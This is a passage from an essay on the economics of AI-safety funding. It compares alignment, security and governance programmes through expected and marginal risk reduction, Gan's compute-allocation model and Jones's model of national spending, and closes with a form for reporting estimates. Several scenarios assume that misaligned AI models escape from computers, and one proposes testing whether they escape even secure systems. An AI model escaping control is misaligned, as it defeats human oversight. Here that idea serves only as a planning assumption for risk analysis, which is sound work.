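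| | Alignment programme | Security programme |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in risk if it succeeds | 8 points | 6 points |
| Chance of success | 20% | 50% |
| Expected fall in risk | 1.6 points | 3 points |
| Cost | $40 million | $30 million |
| Cost per point | $25 million | $10 million |

Security is the better investment, even though alignment has the larger Shapley share and the larger effect if it succeeds. If governance were certain to succeed, the cost per point would rise to $50 million for alignment and $15 million for security.

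These are *average* costs for whole programmes. Someone who can add only a little money needs the *marginal* effect, what the next unit of money would achieve. Suppose the funder has paid for both programmes and has another $10 million. That money would raise either alignment's chance of success from 20% to 25% or security's from 50% to 53%. Security would gain less because its programme has already done the easier work.

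The effect of each programme's success has also changed, because the other programme may prevent the four escapes anyway. If it succeeds, alignment would now prevent 6 catastrophes on average, and security would prevent 5.2. The extra money would therefore lower the risk by 0.3 points if spent on alignment ($33 million per point), or by about 0.16 points if spent on security ($64 million per point). It is better spent on expanding alignment, even though security was the better programme to start.

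The effect of adding one more person can differ greatly from the average effect per person. In one model in *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety*, 350 people reduce the risk by 10 percentage points, an average of 286 millionths each. In a second, where returns diminish logarithmically, the next person reduces it by only 49 millionths. A third assumes that growing from 350 people to 10,000 would remove another 10 points, or about 10 millionths per new person. The post calls these models extremely naive, but an employer who used the average to value a new recruit would overstate the benefit about sixfold under the second model and nearly thirtyfold under the third.

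The best source of money or computing power can also change as a programme grows. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) considers an AI company that can take extra computing power for safety research from its customers or from its research on more capable AI. Gan compares how much each choice reduces danger per unit of service that customers lose.

If customers can give up at most 11.5% of their service during the period of rapid AI progress, taking computing power from them loses less value than taking it from capability research, provided customers will get at least 63.5% of the computing power once that period ends. But each further cut hurts customers more than the last. If the limit is three times as high, taking any further computing power from capability research loses less value, however much customers will get later.

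With the lower limit, taking computing power from customers and using more of it for safety early on cuts the risk of catastrophe by 24 percentage points, from 75% to 51%. If the risk at full speed is 25%, the same change cuts it by 11 points, to 14%. These figures, like those in Gan's related model of slower development, depend on assumptions about safety research that nobody has tested.

### How much should a country spend?

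Jones applies the same reasoning to a whole economy. People should keep spending on AI safety until the consumption they give up with the last dollar is worth as much as the lives it is expected to save. If a country spends a share *x* of its income each year, the remaining risk of extinction is

$$\delta(x) = (1-\varphi)\,\delta_0 + \varphi\,\delta_0\,e^{-\alpha x}$$

*δ*₀ is the risk without any spending, *φ* is the largest fraction of it that spending could remove, and *α* measures how effective the spending is. In the baseline case, there is a single 1% risk at the end of ten years, and spending could remove at most half of it. Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk. The baseline case also assumes that a life is worth $10 million and gives no weight to future generations.

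| Assumption changed | Best spending, share of GDP per year | Risk left |
|---|---|---|
| None (the baseline) | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk, not 50% | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| Spending can remove at most a fifth of the risk, not half | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| The starting risk is 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| The starting risk is 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
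| One future generation counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

The results depend heavily on how effective spending is, which nobody has measured. The best amount to spend is lower than in the baseline if spending is less effective, but also if it is much more effective, because a smaller amount then achieves most of the possible risk reduction. If spending were five times less effective than in the baseline, the best amount would be zero. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn from wide ranges. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about two thirds of the simulations and zero in a third.

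The percentages also seem too high for the model's own inputs. Jones calculates that eliminating all the removable risk in the baseline would be worth about 60% of one year's GDP. Yet spending 15.8% a year for ten years costs 158% of a year's GDP and removes only two thirds of that risk. The model appears to compare the value of the lives saved with only one year of lost consumption, although the spending lasts ten years.

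With GDP of about 85,000 dollars per person, the first dollar spent in the baseline buys about 40 cents' worth of safety. If the starting risk were 5%, it would buy about two dollars' worth. Large spending can be justified only if the risk is higher than in the baseline, the measures are more effective, or we give some weight to future generations.

Other large figures don't account for effectiveness either. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), Growiec and Prettner find that a planner would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid existential risk, even if the risk is as low as the least worried AI experts think. But that figure assumes the payment would buy complete safety, which no real programme can offer. According to DT Next's *Future-proofing*, a reprint of a 2025 New York Times article, 1% of American GDP is about $300 billion, while the world spent a little over $100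 million on existential risk from AI in the previous year. This gap suggests that useful projects may lack money, but it doesn't show what the next million dollars would achieve.

### A form for reporting an estimate

A single figure such as "alignment removes 60% of the risk" is useful only to people who share its author's expectations about everything else. A good report lets readers apply their own. Here is one for the 100 futures, with an invented outcome, period and range:

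| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Outcome | An AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years |
| Period | The catastrophe begins between January 2027 and December 2040 |
| Baseline | Companies and governments continue their present practices and adopt none of the three interventions |
| Total risk | 20% at the baseline; the next table covers every combination |
| Assumed dependence | Each preventable catastrophe needs two of three conditions (a misaligned model, weak security and lax rules). Each intervention removes one condition completely and does not affect the others |
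| Range | 10% to 40% at the baseline, with every risk in the next table rising or falling in proportion |
| Finding that would change it | Misaligned models escape in tests even from computers that meet the security standard |

The last three columns of the next table show how many percentage points each intervention would remove if added to those already in place.

| In place | Total risk | Add alignment | Add security | Add governance |
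|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 12 | 8 | 12 |
| Alignment | 8% | – | 4 | 4 |
| Security | 12% | 8 | – | 8 |
| Governance | 8% | 4 | 4 | – |
| Alignment and security | 4% | – | – | 0 |
| Alignment and governance | 4% | – | 0 | – |
| Security and governance | 4% | 0 | – | – |
| All three | 4% | – | – | – |

A reader who thinks governance has a 70% chance of success, and that nobody else will fund the other two, can combine the first and fourth rows. Alignment would then lower the risk by 0.3 × 12 + 0.7 × 4, or 6.4 points, and security by 5.2. At the ends of the range, both effects would halve or double together, so the range affects how much is worth spending but not which intervention is better value.

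The finding in the last line of the form could change that choice. If misaligned models can escape even from secure computers, only alignment can prevent the four escapes, and the risk with both security and governance is 8% instead of 4%. Once governance is in place, alignment still removes 4 points, but security removes none. A funder who expects governance to succeed should consider paying for those tests before choosing between alignment and security.
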